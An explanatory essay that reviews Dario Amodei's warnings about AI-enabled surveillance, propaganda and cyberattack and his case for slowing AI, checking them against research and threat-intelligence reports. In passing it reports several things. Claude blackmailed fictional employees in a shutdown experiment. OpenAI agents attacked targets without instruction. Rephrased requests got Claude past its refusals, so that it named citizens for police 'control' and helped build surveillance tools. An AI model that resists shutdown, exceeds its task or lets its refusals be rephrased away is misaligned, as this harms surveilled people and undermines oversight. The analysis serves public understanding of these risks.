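# Dario Amodei on AI surveillance, propaganda and cyberattack, and his case for slowing AI development

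## What has Amodei argued, and in which documents?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He has argued that AI could let governments watch and persuade whole populations person by person, and that it makes cyberattacks much easier. Since September 2026 he has also argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and that the law should require this.

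Amodei started out as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up medical research, and that by 2016 he was also working on AI's risks. He became vice president of research at OpenAI. He and his sister Daniela left in 2021 to co-found Anthropic, according to the e-Discovery Team blog post *Dario Amodei’s Vision*.

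Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reviews the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, ahead of a planned stock market listing. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times the figure for the same months of 2025, and the company had 5,300 employees. Nearly half the revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic for users. Customers use Claude for tasks such as answering questions and writing code. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, describes the company's more ambitious plan for millions of autonomous Claude "collaborators" working on assignments that last weeks.

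Amodei sells the technology he warns about. When he proposed new federal rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted more accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance, or uses frightening scenarios as marketing. His interest in the outcome doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to check his factual premises against evidence from people who don't work for him.

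Claude's most capable versions are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable general AI models at a given time. Few companies can afford to train one, and Amodei wants the law to govern those companies' conduct. The two state laws he supported in 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Powerful AI, and why he expects it soon

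Many of Amodei's warnings concern what he calls "powerful AI", a term he prefers to the more common "artificial general intelligence". He defined it in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 and has kept the definition since. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do with a keyboard, a mouse, a camera and an internet connection. It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

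Different parts of the definition matter for different dangers. Breaking into a well-defended computer system may well take genius, but reading citizens' messages for signs of disloyalty takes only many AI systems that are cheap to run. Some of what Amodei fears could therefore happen before any system meets the full definition.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay of January 2026, gives his reasons for expecting powerful AI soon. The first is scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably on essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add training tasks and compute (the computing power used to train or run a model). He and his co-founders were among the first to document this trend, which had held for about a decade. He also points to the models' recent progress. Three years earlier they had struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely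 write a line of code, but by January 2026 some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about four hours, with 50% reliability.

His last reason is a feedback loop in which AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up work on the next generation of AI. Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help. If he is right, extending the existing trend underestimates the pace of progress.

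From this he concluded that there was a decent chance of powerful AI within one or two years and a very strong chance within the next few, though he granted that AI might advance much more slowly. The inference is weakened by the fact that steady progress on skills people can measure is weaker evidence about skills they can't, such as good judgement over a project lasting months. His claim about the feedback loop also relied on what he could see inside Anthropic, which his readers could not check. Still, the forecast looks less bold now. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that this was starting to happen at other companies too.

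### The five risks

The January essay is organised around a thought experiment. Suppose that in about 2027 a country of 50 million people appears, all of them more capable than any living Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and able to think many times faster than anyone else. What should the national security adviser of a major state worry about? Amodei lists five things:

1. Autonomy risks. The new country may have hostile goals of its own, and may be able to dominate the world through weapons, cyber operations, influence or manufacturing.
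2. Misuse for destruction. The country does as it is told, and terrorists or other rogue actors hire some of its people to cause destruction far beyond their own abilities.
3. Misuse for seizing power. A dictator or a rogue company built the country and controls it, and uses it to gain dominant power over everyone else.
4. Economic disruption. The country is peaceful, but it is so productive that it causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth in very few hands.
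5. Indirect effects. Science and technology change so quickly that the change itself destabilises societies, in ways that nobody can list in advance.

Amodei classes surveillance and propaganda as misuse for seizing power, along with autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy. He discusses cyberattack mainly under misuse for destruction, in a single paragraph. He gives biological weapons much more space because cyberattacks are far less likely to kill people and because he sees at least some hope that defenders can keep up. He also mentions hacking in the passage on surveillance, where he imagines a government using powerful AI to break into other people's computer systems and read their contents.

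Amodei worries about small actors causing destruction and large actors seizing power. He explains in a footnote that anyone who wants to seize power has to overcome everybody else, so he worries about those who are already strong. But where causing destruction is much easier than defending against it, even weak actors can do terrible harm, and there are many more of them.

### Misuse and loss of control

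Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for their own ends. Loss of control, which Amodei calls "autonomy risks", is harm done by an AI system acting against the wishes of its developers and users.

The January essay gives examples of both misuse and loss of control. The misuse had already happened in large-scale, AI-led cyberattacks, some of them espionage on behalf of states. In a laboratory experiment, Anthropic's researchers told Claude that they were about to shut it down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, although nobody had asked it to. Frontier models from the other major developers often did the same in the same test. No real person was harmed, but the behaviour is a small-scale version of what Amodei means by loss of control.

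Misuse and loss of control call for different remedies. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Anthropic, for instance, runs a separate program alongside Claude to detect and block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. The program accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. Much of that work is called alignment, which means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend.

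Alignment does nothing to stop a government from using AI against its own citizens, and could even make this worse. Amodei points out that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. A perfectly obedient AI system would have no such limits. A company's safeguards also do little if the government owns the model or can force the company to remove them. To address this kind of misuse, he instead favors legal limits on what democratic governments may do with AI, and export controls that keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from the Chinese Communist Party.

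If the point of slowing down is to give alignment research time to catch up, then a slowdown directly addresses loss of control, but its effect on surveillance or propaganda is much less obvious. Cyberattacks can belong to either category, since a criminal may direct an AI system to break into a company's network, or a group of AI agents may do it unprompted. In his September essay, Amodei cites a case of the second kind, in which agents from OpenAI attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task.

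### The documents, from 2024 to 2026

Amodei writes about surveillance and propaganda mainly in his essays of January and June 2026, and argues for slowing AI development mainly in those of September and November. He mentions cyberattacks in all four.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good that powerful AI could do, especially in medicine. But in the section on governance, Amodei wrote that AI seemed likely to enable much better propaganda and surveillance, and he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in powerful AI, partly by denying chips to their adversaries. He called for a slowdown almost two years later.

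On 5 June 2025 the *New York Times* published an article by Amodei opposing a Republican proposal in the Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. It opened with the blackmail experiment, as OODA Loop's *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don’t Let A.I. Companies off the Hook* shows. The Hill reported in *Anthropic CEO* that he found the motives behind the ban understandable, since its supporters wanted to avoid a patchwork of inconsistent state laws. But he objected that without a federal plan, the ban would leave the country with neither state rules nor national ones, in a passage that the Senate Commerce Committee quoted in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025), he asked for a national transparency standard for AI companies, so that the public could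 see risks as they emerged.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, added the list of five risks and Amodei's fullest argument about surveillance and propaganda. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for the remedies than for the warnings. Amodei's position on slowing AI was then nearly the opposite of his later one. He called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build it nearly as fast, and authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies held back. He thought at most a "slight moderation" was possible, in which export controls would hold China back for a few years and the democracies could use some of that lead to build more carefully.

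By 10 June 2026, when he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had decided that transparency was no longer enough, largely because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had in his view shown that frontier models were a real danger to computer security. He now wanted compulsory outside testing of the most capable models and a government power to block their release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Axios described his ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. He also returned to surveillance, though not to propaganda, and pointed to a gap in American law that lets the government buy from private companies personal data it would otherwise need a warrant to demand.

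That same month, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported on an Anthropic blog post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that developers in other countries agreed and someone could enforce the deal.

Amodei made the case for slowing AI development in his own name in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. The essay calls for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons, the acceleration of AI research by AI itself and the incident with OpenAI's agents, and set out a plan that runs from voluntary steps by companies to coordination between governments. The risks he lists near the start are losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption,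 but not surveillance or propaganda. Karpf (2026) published a critical reply, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the following week.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlines federal legislation to put the call for pacing into effect and describes what Anthropic had begun to do voluntarily in the meantime. Amodei still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

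## How would AI make mass surveillance cheaper and more revealing?

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei imagines a government that uses powerful AI to list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so. To make and use such a list, a state has to obtain data about its citizens, turn it into readable text, work out which records belong to the same person, infer what that person thinks, and act on it. Secret police have long done this by hand for some people, and he argues that AI would let a government do it for everybody.

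### From scattered records to a list of names

A government can buy data, record it or steal it. The US government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, as Anthropic pointed out in February 2026 during a contract dispute with the US military. Amodei thinks the US constitution would probably also allow the government to record every conversation people hold in public, such as on a street corner. The AI-led cyberattacks he describes would let a government steal data it couldn't buy or record.

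Recordings on that scale used to be nearly useless because nobody could listen to them all. Speech recognition programs can now transcribe them, and language models can summarise the transcripts.

The next step is linking records. An official learns very little from a phone record, a forum post and a train booking until someone connects all three to one person. Anthropic's statement calls such data scattered and "individually innocuous", and the worry is what it reveals once software combines it.

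The next step is inference, which makes surveillance more revealing as well as cheaper. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that an AI system could analyse widely available information and infer "the innermost details of every citizen's life". A person who has never criticised the government may still read certain websites, know certain people and stop talking when certain subjects come up. Finally, the government acts on what it has learned. In the January essay, an AI system that follows billions of conversations detects pockets of disloyalty as they form, and the state stamps them out before they grow.

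### The staff a police state needs

This argument rests on Amodei's point that autocrats need people to carry out their orders. The number of people a state can employ, and what those people are willing to do, therefore limit what an autocrat can do.

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and, by historians' estimates, between 170,000 and 190,000 informants in a country of roughly 16 million. That was about one employee for every 180 inhabitants, still far too few to follow what everyone said. The Stasi's files didn't keep the regime in power either. On 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces sent to stop them stood aside.

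AI plainly reduces the number of people needed for surveillance and repression. It is harder to judge how much it reduces the need for people willing to take part, because reluctance probably matters most at the last step, when a soldier faces a crowd. A clerk who summarises letters never has to face the person who wrote them. Replacing the soldier would take the fully autonomous drones that Amodei describes elsewhere in the essay, and those are a forecast. He also makes a more modest point that applies sooner, which is that a tool needing only a few operators makes it easier to get around the rules democracies have to stop their armies and spies from turning on their own citizens. A small office also has fewer people who might object or talk to a journalist.

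### What it would cost to read everything

Suppose a government wanted a current AI model to read everything that 16 million people say and write in one day. A rough estimate needs a few assumptions:

- Each person speaks 16,000 words a day, about the average that Mehl, Vazire and colleagues (2007) reported in *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?*, after fitting university students with recorders. Each person also writes 4,000 words, which is a guess and probably a high one.
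- A word makes about 1.3 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process and that companies charge for.
- The model costs $1 per million tokens it reads and $5 per million it writes. That was Anthropic's list price for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025.
- The model writes a note of 200 tokens on each person.

The model would then read 416 billion tokens a day for $416,000 and write its notes for another $16,000. The total is just under 3 cents per person per day, or about $158 million a year, enough to pay about 3,200 employees $50,000 each.

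Hiring people to do all this reading would be unrealistically expensive. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours reads about 115,000 words, so the government would need 2.8 million full-time readers, more than one in six of the country's inhabitants. If every full-time Stasi employee had done nothing but read, they would have covered about 3% of the total.

The estimate leaves out transcription, which could easily cost more than the reading. At 150 words a minute, 16,000 words is 107 minutes of speech. If transcription costs $0.003 a minute, an assumption in line with commercial prices, it adds about $1.9 billion a year. A government that ran free speech-recognition software on its own computers would pay much less. The estimate also leaves out the cost of microphones, and Amodei says that reading in-person conversations depends on someone building or commandeering the recording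 devices. Written messages need neither transcription nor microphones, and reading those alone, notes included, would cost about $36 million a year.

By the same calculation, reading the speech and text of China's 1.4 billion people would cost about $14 billion a year. A large state could afford that, so the cost of reading no longer protects anyone from mass surveillance. Capturing speech and sending people to act on what the model finds are still expensive.

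### What models can infer from ordinary writing

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models available that year real profiles from the discussion site Reddit and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex. The models' first guess was correct up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators and in a 240th of the time. Removing identifying details from the text beforehand did not protect people effectively.

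Political opinions are closer to what Amodei fears. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two models could guess the party of 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and of about 2,000 Reddit users whom the researchers labelled by their popularity in partisan forums. It measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's guesses for a party that are correct with the share of that party's supporters it identifies. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 here.

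Using only posts on non-political topics, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. Posts about religion were almost as revealing as posts about politics, while those about sport, music and fashion revealed less. Single texts were weak evidence, but results improved after combining many posts by the same person and relying on the ones where the model reported most confidence, which a government with a large archive could do.

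These scores don't show how accurately a system could identify dissidents. The sample was split evenly between supporters of two parties, who differ in many visible ways and mostly had no reason to hide their political views. Opponents of a dictatorship are a minority of unknown size, and they have good reason to be careful.

AI can also identify the people behind anonymous accounts. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and handles from the account data and gave the rest to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

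The same researchers also tried matching 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the system set so that 99% of its answers were correct, it found 45.1% of the matches. An older statistical method, which needs neatly structured data, found 0.1%. Performance fell slowly as the pool of candidates grew. A coarse extrapolation suggests that with 100 million candidates, the system could still identify about 27% of people if set so that 90% of its answers were correct.

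Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rate is probably inflated, because people who once linked their forum account to their real name are easier to find than people who never did. Their one test on people whose identities were really hidden used interview transcripts that Anthropic had published with some details removed. By the researchers' own manual check, the agent identified 9 of 33 scientists and got 2 wrong. One of the paper's six authors works at Anthropic, though ETH Zurich ran the main experiments. The paper also supports a narrower claim than Amodei's, because a skilled investigator could have used the same clues. The model's advantage is that it works through them for a few dollars.

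### How many people would the list get wrong?

Suppose 1% of a country's people oppose the government, and the government runs a classifier (a program that sorts people into categories) over everyone. The classifier has 95% sensitivity, so it flags 95% of the real opponents, and 95% specificity, so it clears 95% of everybody else. For every million people, the result looks like this:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
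|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opponents | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 16% of the people on the classifier's list oppose the government. The other 84% are there by mistake, because so few people oppose the government that even a small error rate among everyone else produces more wrong names than right ones. In a country of 16 million, the classifier would wrongly list 792,000 people.

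The 95% figure is optimistic, since Lee and colleagues reached only about 80% sensitivity and specificity on Reddit in a much easier task. If both were 80%, fewer than 4% of the names would be right.

A state could improve the list by checking the 59,000 flagged people a second time. If that check were just as accurate and made independent mistakes, 78% of the remaining names would be right. But a similar model rereading the same messages would probably repeat many of the first check's mistakes. The state could instead list only the people about whom the model is most confident, but it would miss most of the others. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could still find 9% of the identifiable people, with nine in ten answers correct, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match.

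A repressive government may not bother with either. Mistakes harm the people on the list, and they can't sue. Even the uncorrected list lets the police ignore 94% of the population, and the first step against a suspect can take little effort, such as a summons or closer monitoring. An official may think it much worse to miss the organiser of a protest than to question five harmless people. Arbitrary mistakes can even help the government, since people who don't know what gets someone listed will avoid anything that might.

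This tolerance has a limit, because officers have to visit the people on the list, and a government that harasses hundreds of thousands of loyal citizens may lose the loyalty of some of them. Still, a court has much more reason than a secret police force to reject such a list because of its errors.

### What governments already do with AI

Much of the evidence about how governments use language models for surveillance comes from the companies that sell the models. These companies can see what users typed but usually not what happened afterwards, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers surveillance operations that the company shut down between January and July 2026, and describes its cases as notable rather than typical.

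One was a Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups. According to Anthropic, it had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and its files recorded scandals and other potential leverage. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for Amodei's claim about staff.

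A case in Mali illustrates nearly every step of this process. A single consultant, probably based in Bamako, the capital, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises a speaker who changes SIM cards, matches people against the national biometric register and infers secret meetings. A language model writes a dossier on any phone number on request, and the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from this component. Claude did the engineering, but the finished platform runs on other models in Mali, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down.

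Anthropic also found two linked Iranian units whose shared case files had fields for a person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, plus a tab marked "action". One unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. The other built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected users' identities.

If human reluctance once limited repression, a model's refusals might also help limit it. So far, those refusals have been inconsistent. Claude refused one Chinese request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased it, Claude produced guidance that named 10 private citizens for what the police call "control". It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling but helped with much of their surveillance software. Users who meet too much resistance can also switch to other models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's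 head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026) that some had moved to open-source models. He said AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

OpenAI's disclosures describe an earlier and more tentative stage. *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) reports on users, probably in China, who were promoting a tool to find online calls for protests about human rights in China. The tool's code mostly referred to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had deployed the tool. Lee and colleagues tested the same model, and it scored 0.534 on single Reddit texts, barely better than chance, though poor performance would not necessarily stop a government from buying a surveillance tool.

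Amodei cites Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live, as his example of AI surveillance already in use. The Washington Times (2025) puts the number of Uyghurs imprisoned there at more than 1 million, and says the US State Department declared China's campaign against them a genocide in 2021, which China denies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user with likely government ties who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone built the system.

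OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese police campaign to silence critics at home and abroad that used locally run AI models and still employed at least hundreds of people. When AI makes labour cheaper, a government can cut staff, as the religious affairs unit did, or do more with the staff it has.

The clearest example in the United States is the database of suspicious activity reports that banks and other firms send to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. According to *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, FinCEN receives about 4 million reports a year and reads almost none of them, while agents of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, search the database about a million times a year. Those searches don't require AI, but if a report averages 2,000 tokens, a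 model at the Haiku price could read a year's worth for about $8,000.

Governments already use AI to build interception systems, sort posts by political sensitivity and write files on people who already interested them. All the surveillance cases Anthropic published involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used its more capable Fable or Mythos models. Nobody has shown that a state can read everything its people say, or reliably find opponents who have never revealed their opposition. Both remain Amodei's forecasts. The first now seems to depend on having enough money and microphones. The second depends on how much people's ordinary behaviour reveals about their politics, which better models can't change.

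### Whom Amodei fears most

Amodei ranks the actors that might misuse AI to seize or keep power by their access to AI, the political power they start with and their history of repression. In order of severity, they are:

1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there, and that the Chinese people are its most likely victims.
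2. Democracies with leading AI industries. He wants them to have AI for defence, but fears that they could turn it on their own citizens, and notes that some of their safeguards are already eroding.
3. Non-democratic countries with large datacenters. Most can't develop frontier models, but they could seize the computers on their territory and run such models on them.
4. AI companies, his own included. They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

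The ranking fits his worry about a seizure of power better than it fits everyday surveillance. Mali has no frontier AI company, yet it got a national interception platform from one consultant with a Claude subscription. His list also omits commercial suppliers, but someone was using an account that Anthropic later banned to build a system for sorting social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. Anthropic traced the account to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, whose likely customers were in the Gulf.

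## Can AI change people's minds one by one?

Amodei thinks a government that uses files on its citizens to decide whom to punish could also use AI to change what they believe, so that it has to punish fewer of them. In his January 2026 essay, he imagines models far more powerful than today's, built into people's daily lives and able to study and influence each person over months or years. He thinks they could probably succeed in "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". An unscrupulous leader could then keep a population loyal even under repression that would normally make it rebel. Many people already worry about TikTok as a channel for Chinese propaganda, and he expects a personal AI agent that has collected information about someone for years to be dramatically more powerful.

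This is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, so no experiment can settle it. But it depends on several things that researchers can measure in current models:

- **Skill:** how far one conversation moves someone's opinion, compared with what a human persuader could do.
- **Personal data:** how much more persuasive a model becomes when it knows about the person.
- **Long exposure:** whether influence builds up over weeks and months.
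- **Covertness:** whether persuasion works on people who don't know it is happening.
- **Durability:** how much of the change is left later.
- **Reach:** how many people will talk to the model at all.

### Attachment and "AI psychosis"

Amodei's own evidence is a single sentence that mentions "AI girlfriends", chatbots that people treat as romantic partners, and "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that begin or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. He takes both as signs that current models can have a powerful psychological influence, but gives no figures for either.

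Cases like these can show that strong influence is possible, but not how common it is. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so some of them will become psychotic for unrelated reasons. To find out how often the chatbot was the cause, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use one.

AI psychosis and AI girlfriends also involve a different kind of influence from propaganda. A propagandist wants to bring many people to one chosen belief. In the typical account of AI psychosis, the chatbot agrees with ideas the user brought to it and elaborates on them, so different users end up with different beliefs that nobody planned. Someone with an AI girlfriend usually went looking for a companion. Neither case involves a model talking a person out of views they were content with.

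People's attachment to chatbots is better evidence that AI can hold their attention. People ignore most propaganda, but someone who is fond of a chatbot comes back to it every day and confides in it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on the long-term effects of personalised models, describes an earlier study in which users whose AI could draw on their previous chats saw it more as a friend and less as a tool. Messages from friends can be unusually persuasive. But the main persuasion experiments used chatbots that the researchers had assigned, so they don't show how persuasive a trusted companion could be.

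### What one conversation can do

The strongest evidence on persuasive skill comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

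The researchers gave the humans a good chance. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
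| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI model ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

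AI's advantage came mostly from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply and began almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the coached debaters were just as persuasive. The unrestricted models made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. That is a problem in itself, but producing more arguments than anyone could type is quite different from the intimate, patient influence that Amodei describes.

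Training models with more compute has so far made them only modestly more persuasive, which weakens a reply Amodei might make, that much more powerful models would also be much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on more than 42,000 British adults and 707 political issues. A model trained with ten times as much compute moved opinion about 1.6 points further. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add less than 5 points. Among models that AI companies had trained for commercial use, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Training open models specifically to persuade added 2.3 points on average, and made Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. So a government wouldn't need a frontier model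 to get most of the effect. The trend so far doesn't suggest a jump to brainwashing, though powerful AI might discover methods that don't fit it.

The topic matters too, because many people have never thought hard about a given policy proposal, while their choice of candidate is often part of who they are. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot for about six minutes before the 2024 presidential election. Supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost 4 points towards Donald Trump after talking to a pro-Trump bot, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. These shifts are small, but Vargiu and Nai point out in the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that they exceed the average effect of political advertising. Chen,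 Kalla and Le (2026) ran experiments with 19,145 people for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and also found that frontier models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of those they tested.

Loyalty to a government is probably more like support for a candidate than like an opinion on a policy. The bots in the election study also had little effect on people who already agreed with them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a similar asymmetry on housing, immigration and economic policy. Conversations designed to weaken people's views made them less confident for up to 21 days, but those designed to strengthen their views had no detectable effect. If that holds more widely, AI would be better at making a government's opponents less sure of their views than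 at making its supporters more loyal.

AI's ability to persuade is therefore well established for text conversations with strangers who have agreed to talk. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on opinions. But an average shift of 13 points on a policy question is far less than converting people to "any desired ideology".

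### What personal data adds

Amodei's comparison with TikTok relies on the AI agent having information about the person, which a government could get through surveillance. So far, this kind of information has added very little to AI's persuasiveness.

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalisation. They told models each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They trained models on conversations together with participants' opinions and nine personal details, such as age, gender and party. They also trained a separate model to pick the reply most likely to persuade each person. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

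*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) also found that messages tailored to the individual were not much more persuasive than one generic message, probably because an argument that works well on one person tends to work on others too. The paper found little benefit from conversation either. That is harder to reconcile with the British results, in which a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

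However, a few personal details reveal much less about someone than years of their private life would. An agent that reads a person's messages might know that they are in debt, whose approval they want, and when they are too tired to argue. Weak evidence suggests that richer data could make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot adapted its replies to physiological readings from the user. Users who didn't know this rated the chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale, and the difference was smaller when users knew. But the experiment covered only 96 conversations, and the ratings don't show whether users changed their minds.

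Tailoring messages to people's age, party and stated opinions can be more or less ruled out as a way to brainwash them. It is still unclear whether tailoring based on intimate knowledge of a person is much more powerful, and Amodei's argument depends most on that question.

### Persuasion that people don't notice

The experiment closest to his scenario also gives it the least support. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

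Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument.

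The covert influence may have had little effect partly because users rarely encountered it. Most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, and an agent that managed someone's news, shopping and correspondence would have many more opportunities to influence them. The comparison probably also overstates the open conversation's advantage, since that conversation came at the end of the study and its effect had less time to fade. Still, the study tested weeks of hidden influence on ordinary users and found almost no effect.

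A chatbot's unplanned political leanings seem to matter even less. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models clearly shifted people's opinions when told to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when only asked to inform.

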